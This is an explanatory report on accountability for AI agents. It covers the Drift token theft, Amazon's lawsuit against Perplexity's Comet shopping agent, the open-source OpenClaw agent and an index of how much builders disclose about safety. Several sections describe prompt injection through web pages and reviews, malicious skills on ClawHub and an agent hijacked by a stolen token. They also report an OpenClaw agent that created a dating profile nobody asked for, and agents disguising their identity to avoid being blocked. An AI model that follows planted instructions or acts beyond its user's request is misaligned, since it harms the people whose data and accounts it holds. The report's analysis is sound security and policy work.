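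Salesforce has no row in the table because it neither built nor deployed this agent, but it held the records and set the rules for connecting to them. The company said that the theft did not result from a flaw in its platform, which was true but incomplete. On 20 August it worked with Salesloft to cancel Drift's tokens, and it removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesforce could therefore stop the access for every customer at once, which no single deployer could do.

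Salesloft and Salesforce alerted the deployers, which then had to work out whose information they had lost. Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was affected and told its customers on 2 September. It had searched the stolen support requests and found 104 of its own access tokens, which it replaced. Cloudflare apologised and accepted responsibility for choosing the tool. A customer who had written to Cloudflare for help might never have heard of Salesloft, and would have had no way to request anything from it.

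The deployers paid for most of the immediate work themselves, including the investigations, the new passwords and the letters to customers. Some of the people affected sued. How much each deployer could recover from Salesloft depended on its own contract. HubSpot's general terms cap its liability, with no exception for data breaches. Under similar terms, a business that paid $30,000 a year for a chat agent and spent $400,000 cleaning up after the theft would recover at most $30,000. The deployer could be worse off if the same theft happened through an outside agent connected to HubSpot. HubSpot disclaims all liability for other companies' products, and the deployer would have to cover HubSpot's costs if the victims sued HubSpot over the deployer's use of one.

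At least one deployer, the login company Okta, avoided the loss. The thieves tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account, but the attempt failed because Okta had restricted the internet addresses from which its tokens would work. Any deployer could have set the same restriction, although it would have needed to know which addresses Drift used. Salesloft was better placed to supply that list than hundreds of customers were to compile it, and Salesforce was best placed to require one from every app in its marketplace.

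## Perplexity's Comet browser and the dispute with Amazon over who is acting

Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI agent that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon sued Comet's maker, Perplexity, in November 2025 to keep the agent out of its store. In August 2026 a federal appeals court concluded that, under US hacking law, the shopper accesses Amazon's computers and Perplexity probably does not. The ruling did not settle who pays when the agent makes a mistake, or whether Amazon can block agents by other means.

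### How Comet works and what was known about its safety

Comet runs on the user's own machine and loads pages much as Chrome does. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), when a user asks the Assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser then requests the next page from Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, which mattered a great deal in court.

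At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues rated Comet's autonomy L4 to L5, the highest in their Index. ChatGPT Agent asked for approval at checkout, but Comet carried on once it had a task, and users could not easily steer it until it finished. The researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet, no third-party testing and no sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage an agent can do.

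Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in text an agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent follows them. But it had not documented how it tested Comet or the results. During 2025, outside security researchers reported several such weaknesses in Comet. With some, Comet could carry out commands that an attacker had placed on a web page. With others, a specially written link could extract data from services the user had connected.

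These attacks are especially worrying in a browser agent because it reads strangers' text while logged in to its user's accounts. A single Amazon page can include a seller's description and dozens of customer reviews, any of which an attacker could have written. Perplexity may have run tests, but it published no results for its customers to look at.

Comet's handling of data is also in dispute. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports that two Californian users filed a proposed class action on 27 November 2026. They allege that Comet kept sending Perplexity the full address of each page they visited after they had switched off its access to their browsing history, even when they were not using the Assistant. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that one of them had used Comet for online banking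 and medical research. No court has ruled on these claims, and the complaint does not establish that Perplexity used the addresses for advertising or to train models.

### From the lawsuit to the appeal

Amazon says the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by Perplexity's agents, and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser (Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). The alleged disguise involved the user-agent string, a short line of text that a browser sends with each request to identify its software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when the agent was active. Amazon said such a string would have let it block the agent (SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?*, 2026).

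Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to stop its own customers from using Comet because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that would have kept Perplexity's agent out of customers' accounts while the case continued. She found "strong evidence" for Amazon's claim and relied on a fairly similar 2016 case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Power Ventures had gathered people's social media accounts in one place with their permission, and the courts held it liable for continuing to use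 Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court paused the injunction against Perplexity on the day it was due to take effect, so it never came into force (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, threw out the injunction on 4 August, becoming the first federal appeals court to decide such a case about AI agents. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

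### Why the court treated the shopper as the one with access

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that "whoever" means a person or a company, and that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court therefore had to decide whether the user or Perplexity had used it to gain access.

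The court relied on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court defined access as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but the user's browser makes the requests to Amazon. Judge Smith concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity's part in the process does not by itself count as entry.

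This describes well how the data travels, but it is less satisfying about who makes the decisions. Someone who directs a driver by phone doesn't enter the building the driver goes to, but Perplexity's software also does the driving, and the user may only have asked for a cheap kettle. The court noted that the Assistant depends on both the user's direction and Perplexity's servers. It only had to decide whether the user or Perplexity gained entry, and its answer to that narrower question seems right.

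Earlier cases did not settle the matter. The court distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because most of the analysis there was about authorisation. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a browser extension collected only data that Meta had already sent to users, whereas the Assistant moves around a site and takes actions.

The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor. The CFAA creates both criminal and civil liability, and the court worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. It doubted that Congress had intended this in a law against hacking.

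Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason, though that reasoning is weaker under California law. California defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, and its law also covers a person who causes someone else's unauthorised access. Perplexity arguably causes each click by sending the instruction for it. But the court said the law still focuses on the person who gains or causes access, and that this person was the user.

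Amazon's case was also weak on the other requirements for an injunction. SCC Online reports that the judges considered Amazon's evidence of security risks limited. They also expected shoppers who had a bad experience to blame the Assistant they had chosen, not Amazon. They concluded that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology without good reason.

### What Amazon can still try

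The court said that its decision did not create "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The decision addressed only Amazon's chance of winning on the question of access, given the evidence so far. It did not settle whether Comet's visits were authorised, or whether Perplexity would be liable if other evidence showed that it had more control over the Assistant. HaystackID notes that the court also did not address a separate fraud provision of the CFAA, which Amazon had not pressed on appeal.

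A footnote in the August ruling preserved Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service. On 20 September 2026, Amazon used those terms to begin blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the places where Muse could shop. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that shoppers saw a message saying an unauthorised agent had broken the conditions of use that customers had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without being able to see them. The ruling does not require Amazon to admit either Meta's or Perplexity's agent.

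The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. At a hearing in November, the judge suggested that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Because employees are people, such a claim would not require the court to decide whether an AI agent is a person.

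Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, that the judge had dismissed parts of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue. The appeals court's account of Comet depends on the user's browser making the requests. If the evidence shows that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon when someone uses the iPhone version, Amazon would have a much stronger argument about that version. In May, Judge Chesney set the trial for 27 September 2027, according to *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date* (Miller, 2026).

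### Whether users must now pay for their agents' mistakes

The ruling does not make users liable for everything their agents do. The court explicitly left open whether Perplexity could face tort claims, which are civil suits over wrongs such as negligence. If hidden text in a product review made the Assistant send a shopper's address and order history to a stranger, the shopper would be the one who accessed Amazon under the court's reasoning, but that would not excuse Perplexity if it had designed the agent carelessly.

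Calling the agent a tool may even help the shopper, since a car's manufacturer can be liable if the brakes fail, although the driver operates the car. Judges have been slower to apply product liability law to software than to cars, so the shopper might have to rely on negligence law or the contract with Perplexity. The privacy suit against Perplexity concerns what the company allegedly did with users' data, so who accessed Amazon matters little to it.

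Users still bear some risk. If the Assistant orders twenty blenders instead of two, Amazon will probably expect payment from the account holder, who must return the extra eighteen and try to recover any costs from Perplexity. Amazon's terms bind its customers directly, so it could also suspend a shopper for using an agent it has banned. The shopper may not have known about the ban, and at L5 could not easily have stopped the agent partway through a purchase. The law can therefore treat a user as the actor even when the scale Staufer and colleagues use classes them as only an observer.

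Criminal liability is a smaller worry. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that Congress did not design the CFAA to punish breaches of contract. It also points out that Comet enters an account only after the account's owner has logged in and given it access. But since the appeals court did not decide whether this access was authorised, users can't be certain they are safe from such a claim.

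Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, asks whether users could face legal liability and sees drawbacks either way. If every website could create legal barriers through its terms, people might have to check for permission before doing ordinary things online. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and websites need some legal way to keep out hostile visitors.

Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats for popular concerts. As he understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, but RMG kept helping them, for example by sending their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer requests. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Amazon might similarly win against Perplexity on other grounds, especially if it can show that Perplexity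 helped its users avoid detection. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much an agent builder does for its users, which could lead to expensive lawsuits and inconsistent results.

For now, an agent builder can avoid one kind of liability to the websites its product visits, while its duties to its own users remain unsettled. This gives the builder less reason to make its agent safe than it would have if it had to pay for foreseeable failures. Business software contracts divide some of these costs in advance, even if unevenly, but Perplexity and Amazon have no agreement about how Comet should behave in Amazon's store.

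### The power to exclude and the need to identify

Amazon has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out. It launched its own agent, Alexa for Shopping, for US customers in May 2026, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). Its complaint against Perplexity also mentioned advertising. RetailWire quotes Amazon as saying that advertisers pay only for views by real people, so it must build ways to detect and exclude automated visits. When an agent browses in a customer's place, Amazon loses the chance to show that customer ads.

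A platform with this much power can also choose its partners. By November 2025, Amazon had blocked crawlers, programs that collect web pages, from Google, Meta and Perplexity, and had also blocked the agent ChatGPT uses to fetch live information (Modern Retail, *The Amazon Effect*, 2025). Three months later, Amazon announced a partnership with OpenAI that included a $50 billion investment. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* predicts that the two companies could dominate shopping through AI. An independent startup can't offer Amazon anything comparable in return for access to its customers.

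*Amazon Wants Your Store Open*, an episode of the podcast Retail Media Breakfast Club, accuses Amazon of a double standard because Amazon treats a customer's permission as enough when its own agent visits another company's shop. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared outside agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That principle is reasonable, but Amazon's refusal of a shopping agent affects competition far more than a restaurant's refusal of a delivery app.

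There is also a good case for letting Amazon know when an agent is visiting. An agent with access to a customer's account can see past orders and spend money. If Amazon can't tell the agent from the customer, it can't ask for extra confirmation before an unusual purchase or warn customers about an agent that attackers have learned to manipulate. It may also find it harder to spot a thief using a stolen password, since the agent and the thief might both behave unlike the customer. At the June hearing, Amazon's lawyer said that the agents in Brave and Microsoft Edge refuse to enter its store even when a user asks, according to Courthouse News' *Perplexity AI asks Ninth Circuit to allow shopping tool on Amazon*. If that is right, Perplexity gained an advantage over more cautious competitors by ignoring Amazon's objections.

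Amazon can use an agent's identity to protect its customers, but also to shut out a competitor. Perplexity had good reason to expect that Amazon would block Comet if the browser's user-agent string was accurate. A fairer arrangement would require agents to identify themselves and dominant platforms to judge all agents, including their own, by the same published security standards. The appeals court had no reason to consider such a rule and could not have created one by interpreting the word "access."

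### How signed requests could identify an agent

Only seven of the thirty agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that websites could use to recognise them. Six used strings resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. Perplexity published strings for some of its software, but the internet company Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic strings to get around blocks. Even an accurate string is weak evidence of a visitor's identity, because any program can copy it.

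A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. ChatGPT Agent, the only product in the Index that signed its requests, used a standard called HTTP Message Signatures, which works like this:

1. The agent builder creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the other.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to calculate a signature from parts of the request, such as the website's address and the time.
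3. The website checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if someone signed with a different key or changed the signed parts along the way.

Amazon can learn from a valid signature which company's agent is visiting, but not whether the customer approved a purchase. An agent hijacked by a malicious review will still send requests with valid signatures. The standard also doesn't require anyone to sign, so an unsigned request could come from a person, a thief or an agent concealing its identity. Signing therefore helps most when websites give builders a reason to do it, such as reliable access.

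Signing is also easier for some designs than for others. ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so OpenAI can keep the private key on its own machines. Comet runs on the user's computer, where someone could extract a key and use it to make another program look like Comet. Perplexity could keep the key on its servers and sign each request there, but this would involve it more closely in every visit to Amazon, which might weaken its argument that only the user gains access. Agents that run entirely on their builder's servers are the easiest to sign for, but the August ruling is least likely to protect them.

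## OpenClaw, an agent that began outside the large companies

OpenClaw is a free personal agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025, largely by prompting an AI to write the code. Ten weeks later it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. It shows that agents can come from outside the large companies, but many of its users probably run it on a model rented from a frontier lab, and OpenAI now employs Steinberger.

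### How it spread

The first version relayed messages over WhatsApp. Steinberger soon called it Clawd, a pun on Claude, and then Clawdbot. Anthropic's lawyers objected, so he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. When the project announced the last name, it reported 2 million visitors in a single week. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks, which are copies of the code that developers can change. The AI Agent Index accepted open-source projects with 20,000 stars, a threshold OpenClaw would have easily passed a few weeks after the Index's cutoff date.

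The attention came partly from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that another entrepreneur launched in late January. In February the founder of AI.com, who had paid $70 million for the domain, ran a Super Bowl advertisement and promised a secure version of OpenClaw that needed no technical skills. Willison (2026) thought the product looked like vaporware because visitors could only reserve a username.

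Stars measure interest, and the figures for actual use are much less reliable. A Chinese article on Anthropic's pricing, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), repeats an estimate that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running in April. In July, OpenClaw claimed that users were creating 4.5 million agents every week. That would be 234 million a year, so the number probably includes repeated or automated installations and can't be used as a count of people.

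### How it works

A user installs OpenClaw on a laptop or server, connects it to a chat app and chooses a model. She might then text it a request from her phone to check her in for tomorrow's flight. OpenClaw sends her message to the model with a list of the available tools. The model generates a request to search her email, and OpenClaw runs the search on her machine and sends the booking back to the model. This process repeats until the agent can text her a boarding pass.

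The scaffolding, the agent's memory and her passwords stay on her computer. But if the model runs elsewhere, its provider receives the text of each step, including the booking email. OpenClaw's promise of "Your infrastructure. Your keys. Your data." is therefore only partly true for someone who uses a provider's model.

Users add abilities by installing skills. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions for how to do a task and which tools to call. Anyone can publish one on ClawHub, the project's public registry. Users also decide whether the agent must ask before it acts, so the same software can run with close supervision or almost none.

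### Malicious skills and other flaws

Like Comet, OpenClaw reads text written by strangers, so prompt injection could make it send a user's private files to an attacker. A malicious skill is an even easier route for an attacker because the user installs its instructions on purpose. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that such a skill doesn't need a flaw in the software because it can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to.

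Attackers soon began putting malicious skills on ClawHub. At least 14 appeared between 27 and 29 January, most of them posing as cryptocurrency trading tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub*. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, put the number above 230 by 1 February in *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). Many of these used an old trick in which the documentation persuaded the user to download the malware. The security company Koi then found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to come from a single campaign, according to Underhill (2026) in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*.

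Estimates of how common malicious skills were vary widely. Unit 42 cites a finding by another security company, Bitdefender, that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first weeks were malicious. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 skills, judged 49 (1.9%) likely to be malicious. The date of the sample may matter as much as the definition of "malicious", because one attacker can raise the share sharply by uploading hundreds of similar skills, and a cleanup can lower it again. Neither percentage measures how many people installed malicious skills.

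OpenClaw's own code also had serious flaws. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, researchers at DepthFirst discovered in late January that a malicious website could steal the token that controlled a user's agent and take over the agent.

According to Steinberger's unusually detailed public record, OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, or about twelve a day. The maintainers published 535 of them as security advisories, which is a lot for one program in under four months. They closed another 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 labelled critical. Steinberger complains that many reports only pointed out that an agent can run commands, which is its intended function. The people who dismissed the reports also wrote the software, so outsiders may not want to accept every dismissal without checking.

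Volunteers with day jobs did much of the repair work. Tencent added full-time maintainers, the chip company NVIDIA lent engineers, and OpenAI supplied a tool that finds and fixes security flaws. The software company Convex helped maintain ClawHub, and OpenClaw partnered with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to make skills safer. Automated checks also added work. In one month the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation cases, about 460 of which were appeals from authors whose skills the system had wrongly flagged.

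Steinberger also disputes *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and caused some serious failures. He points out that the researchers had switched off the guardrails and given the agents broad control of the machine. OpenClaw, he writes, is for "one trusted person per agent", and anyone who shares an agent also shares its access. This is a fair reason not to treat the results as typical. But ordinary users can choose the same settings, and version 2.0, released in August, added shared sessions while leaving the sandbox off by default.

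### Who owns and runs the project

On 15 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger would join the company and that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" with OpenAI's support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger had already spent 13 years on one company and didn't want to build another. In *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future*, he gives access to the latest models and research as a reason for the move. OpenAI hired Steinberger without buying a company, so regulators had no purchase to review or reverse, unlike in the Manus case.

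The OpenClaw Foundation, an American non-profit, introduced itself in July. It holds the copyright in the code, according to OpenClaw's *Credits*, and publishes it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the software. Remote OpenClaw, an unofficial site, reports that the foundation also owns the name and logo and that OpenAI has no seat on its board. Both claims are plausible, but neither appears in the foundation's announcement.

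That announcement lists ten full-time staff, six of them engineers, who work alongside the volunteers. The University of Michigan is the largest donor, OpenAI is another, and the software company Red Hat became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). Control is less evenly spread than funding, because Steinberger "keeps making the calls", especially the technical ones, while leading a team at OpenAI called Claw Labs. If OpenAI's interests and OpenClaw's ever conflict, he will have responsibilities to both.

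OpenAI also has a growing technical role. When a user picks an OpenAI model, OpenClaw now runs it through the scaffolding of OpenAI's Codex by default. This gives the user Codex's checks on individual actions, but OpenAI then supplies part of the scaffolding as well as the model. If the arrangement became too one-sided, the licence would let other developers continue the project from a copy of the code, though perhaps under another name.

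### How Anthropic changed its terms

In early 2026, many people connected OpenClaw to a Claude subscription, which charges a flat monthly fee for use within set limits. Some left their agents running day and night. Anthropic restricted subscription logins to its own products in February, and from 4 April it stopped covering OpenClaw under subscriptions. Users could still run Claude in OpenClaw if they paid for each request, but The Next Web (2026) reported that costs could rise as much as fiftyfold.

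Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* explains the technical basis for this, which is that Anthropic's own tools save computing by reusing text the model has already processed. Cherny contributed code to help OpenClaw do the same. Steinberger replied that Anthropic had copied OpenClaw's popular features into its own closed product and then locked out open source, according to The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy*.

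Steinberger worked for a competitor by then, so he was hardly neutral, and the shortage of computing power was probably real. But Anthropic restricted other people's tools but not its own. A tighter limit on all heavy use might have saved as much computing power without favouring Claude Code.

Anthropic then changed its policy more than once. In May it planned to give subscribers a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for outside agents. It shelved the plan on 15 June and let third-party apps keep drawing on subscriptions "for now". In October it added credits for paid requests to some of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. In its documentation, Anthropic still forbids developers to route requests through a customer's subscription. Paying by the request is therefore the dependable way to use Claude in OpenClaw, and anyone who budgets for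 a cheaper arrangement may have to adjust at short notice.

### Whose models the users run

There seem to be no public figures on how OpenClaw's usage is split between models. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* said in April that Claude "likely" handled most of the traffic, because it was the strongest model available and Steinberger had first built the software around it. The Next Web similarly described Claude as the preferred model for open-source agents. Both are informed guesses made before the price rise had time to affect usage.

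OpenClaw users can choose from many models, including OpenAI's and open-weight ones such as Moonshot's Kimi. Chinese developers have adapted the software for DeepSeek, and NVIDIA offers a version that installs the company's own open Nemotron models. According to Menlo's 2026 report, open-weight models account for 19% of enterprise usage. Their share among OpenClaw's users could well be higher, since many chose the software to save money or keep control of their data, but this is also a guess.

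The claim that only a few companies build agents is therefore wrong about scaffolding, at least at the start. One person with an AI assistant made a product that large companies then adopted. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, and a few months later Microsoft announced Scout, a business agent that uses OpenClaw's code. Keeping the software safe, however, took paid staff, donated computing and engineers from some of the world's largest technology companies.

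The claim holds up better for models, but an OpenClaw user can replace Claude with GPT or Kimi by changing a setting, while a customer of HubSpot's Breeze has to accept the model HubSpot picks. OpenClaw makes each supplier of frontier models easier to leave, though it doesn't make the supply less concentrated.

### Who could be held to account

In February, computer science student Jack Luo found that his OpenClaw agent had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible partners. He had told the agent to explore sites for AI agents but had not explicitly asked for a dating profile. Another profile on the site used photos of a Malaysian model without her consent. Suppose an OpenClaw agent had posted them and she wanted to hold someone responsible.

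In business software the deployer and the user are often different people, but someone who installs OpenClaw is usually both. That person chose the model, the permissions and the skills, and can switch the agent off, but may not have understood what they were allowing. One maintainer warned that the project was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line. Yet maintainers told GitHub in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* that many newcomers are not programmers, and that some contribute code with an agent's help.

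Steinberger and the maintainers could have prevented some accidents with stricter defaults. The MIT licence provides the software "as is" and disclaims liability for damage. The woman in the photos never accepted that licence, so it doesn't remove her rights, but she would still have to convince a court that people giving away software owed her a duty of care. The foundation, which did not exist in February, at least gives her an organisation to write to. A HubSpot customer might recover up to a year's fees, but the user paid nothing for OpenClaw and can't expect to recover any money.

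If a malicious skill caused the harm, its writer would be the most to blame and probably the hardest to find. ClawHub's moderators can remove the skill, though people who have installed it may keep their copies. The model provider knows who pays for the requests and may be able to refuse them or close the account, but it may see only a request to upload some photos to a website, with no sign that the person in them objected. The dating site could have checked whether its members had agreed to join, and was better placed to do so than anyone who wrote OpenClaw.

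### Whether anyone can stop an OpenClaw agent

A model provider can stop most agents by cancelling the user's API key. If the agent runs on Claude, for example, Anthropic can do this without access to the user's computer, and the agent can do little until the user connects another model.

Open-weight models weaken this control, but how much depends on where they run. A hosting company can refuse to serve a customer, but the customer can take the same model to a competitor. If the model runs on the user's own hardware, no provider can see what the agent is doing or turn it off. For now, the cost of hardware limits how many people can do this with the strongest models, since the largest open-weight ones need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. Smaller models can run at home but are more likely to make mistakes, and OpenClaw recommends strong models as some protection against prompt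 injection.

The foundation has even less power to stop an agent. It can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and it has no authority over the thousands of forks. Email services, banks and chat apps can still block the accounts an agent uses. A fraudster's agent running on a home server would therefore be difficult to shut down, but a service that recognised it could block it fairly easily.

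Governments can also regulate the software's users. China's industry ministry warned early in the year that a badly configured OpenClaw could expose users to attacks and data breaches, according to iTnews' *OpenClaw founder joins OpenAI*. In March, Chinese authorities restricted its use at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. They needed no cooperation from Steinberger or any model provider. Such an order works much better in an office where someone manages the computers than on a hobbyist's laptop. Meanwhile, several Chinese local governments were trying to build an industry around the same software.

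### The case for open agents and the case against

Anyone can inspect an open agent. *ClawdPwned* could audit thousands of skills because ClawHub was public, and independent researchers could search OpenClaw's code for flaws and suggest repairs. Perplexity, by contrast, published no test results for Comet. But much of the inspection of OpenClaw happened after people had given it their passwords. Researchers can also learn little from the code around a rented model about how the model will behave when a stranger sends an email meant to mislead it.

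Openness also helps competition and gives users more control than they have with a product like Breeze. When Anthropic raised the cost of running OpenClaw, users could move their agent to another model and keep its memory and skills. They can also read the agent's instructions, change its permissions and keep an old version that works.

The main objection to open agents is that no one is required to protect the people who use them or are affected by them. The MIT licence doesn't oblige anyone to test a release, watch for misuse, warn users about a flaw or recall a dangerous version, and some AI laws exempt open-source software from certain duties. OpenClaw's maintainers did much of this work anyway, and releases now go through automated tests and a sign-off. However, the project's fame brought them help, whereas an obscure fork with the same access to someone's email may have only one maintainer,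 who has lost interest.

This is a stronger argument for safer defaults than for closed code. The people who most need a sandbox probably don't know enough to turn one on. The foundation could turn it on for every new installation, though some skills would stop working until users gave them access. This default would protect people who never read security notices, and new forks would inherit it unless their developers removed it.

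## How much each kind of builder discloses about safety

OpenClaw's maintainers published hundreds of security advisories about their own software, but the builders of most leading agents publish far less. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the thirty agents in their Index and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries (56%). Frontier labs disclose more than established software firms do. Labs report on how their models behave and whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, while software firms mostly show that they protect customers' data.

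### The eight fields

Each agent has an entry for:

- Guardrails: measures against harmful actions, such as asking before a purchase.
- Sandboxing: whether the agent runs in an isolated environment.
- Risks evaluated: which dangers the developer looked for.
- Internal safety evaluations: how the developer tested the agent, and the results.
- Third-party testing: outside tests of the agent itself, which excludes general compliance audits.
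- Benchmarks: the developer's own scores on standard tests of what the agent can do.
- Bug bounties: rewards or official channels for outsiders who report flaws.
- Known incidents: safety incidents or vulnerabilities reported during 2025.

Guardrails are the best documented, and only nine of the thirty agents have no public information about them. Eighteen agents have a bug bounty or another official way to report flaws, and nine have documented sandboxing. Testing is the least documented. Developers have published no internal safety test results for 25 agents, and there is no information about third-party testing for 23. Nine agents have published capability scores, almost twice as many as have published internal safety results. Staufer and colleagues call this a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish reassuring principles but are selective about the evidence.

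Enterprise agents have the highest share of missing entries, at 66% (69 of 104), followed by browser agents at 60% (24 of 40) and chat agents at 44% (42 of 96). In the first version of the Index, browser agents were missing slightly more than enterprise agents, 64% against 63%, according to the University of Cambridge. A single entry changes the browser agents' share by 2.5 percentage points because there are only five of them, which is too few to rank the two groups reliably. Chat agents had a much smaller share of missing entries in both versions.

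Developers disclose little more evidence about safety for more autonomous agents. The AI Agent Index puts 13 agents at "frontier levels of autonomy", and the developers of only four of them disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

### A full entry beside a nearly empty one

Claude Code is the only agent with information in all eight fields. The table compares its entry in the AI Agent Index with the entry for Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building business agents.

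| Field | Claude Code | Agentforce |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Model trained to refuse malicious instructions; asks before it edits files or runs commands | Can require an identity check before sensitive actions; customers can add their own limits |
| Sandboxing | Can isolate commands from the network and from other files | None found |
| Risks evaluated | Misuse of agents, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 | None found |
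| Internal safety evaluations | The same section of that card | None found |
| Third-party testing | A benchmark of attacks on agents by the security company Gray Swan, in the same card | None found |
| Benchmarks | The same card | None found |
| Bug bounty | Yes | Yes |
| Known incidents | A cyber-espionage campaign | None found |

A system card is a developer's published report on the capabilities, tests and risks of a model or agent. Four of Claude Code's eight entries come from a single card about the underlying model, Opus 4.5. The researchers' rule was to ignore evaluations of a model alone. They could reasonably make an exception because the card has a section on agents, but a test of Opus 4.5 with one set of tools may not match how Claude Code behaves on a programmer's laptop. Some of the guardrails in the entry, such as blocking risky websites and confirming purchases, seem more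 relevant to a browser than to a coding tool.

This looseness affects one of the most quoted results in the Index, that only four agents have agent-specific system cards: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues credit only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use with a dedicated card. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is also not one of the thirty listed products, although Google's Gemini is. The count is therefore between one and four, depending on how strict one is.

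Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi OK Computer are at the other extreme, with information in only one field each. Manus is among the eight agents with an incident or a reported security concern, so its only completed field must be the one for known incidents. The company may not have disclosed that information itself.

Even a filled entry can contain little detail. Across the whole Index, entries with any information average 14 words, and a bare "Yes" for a bug bounty counts as much as a long section of test results.

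### The thirty agents sorted by builder

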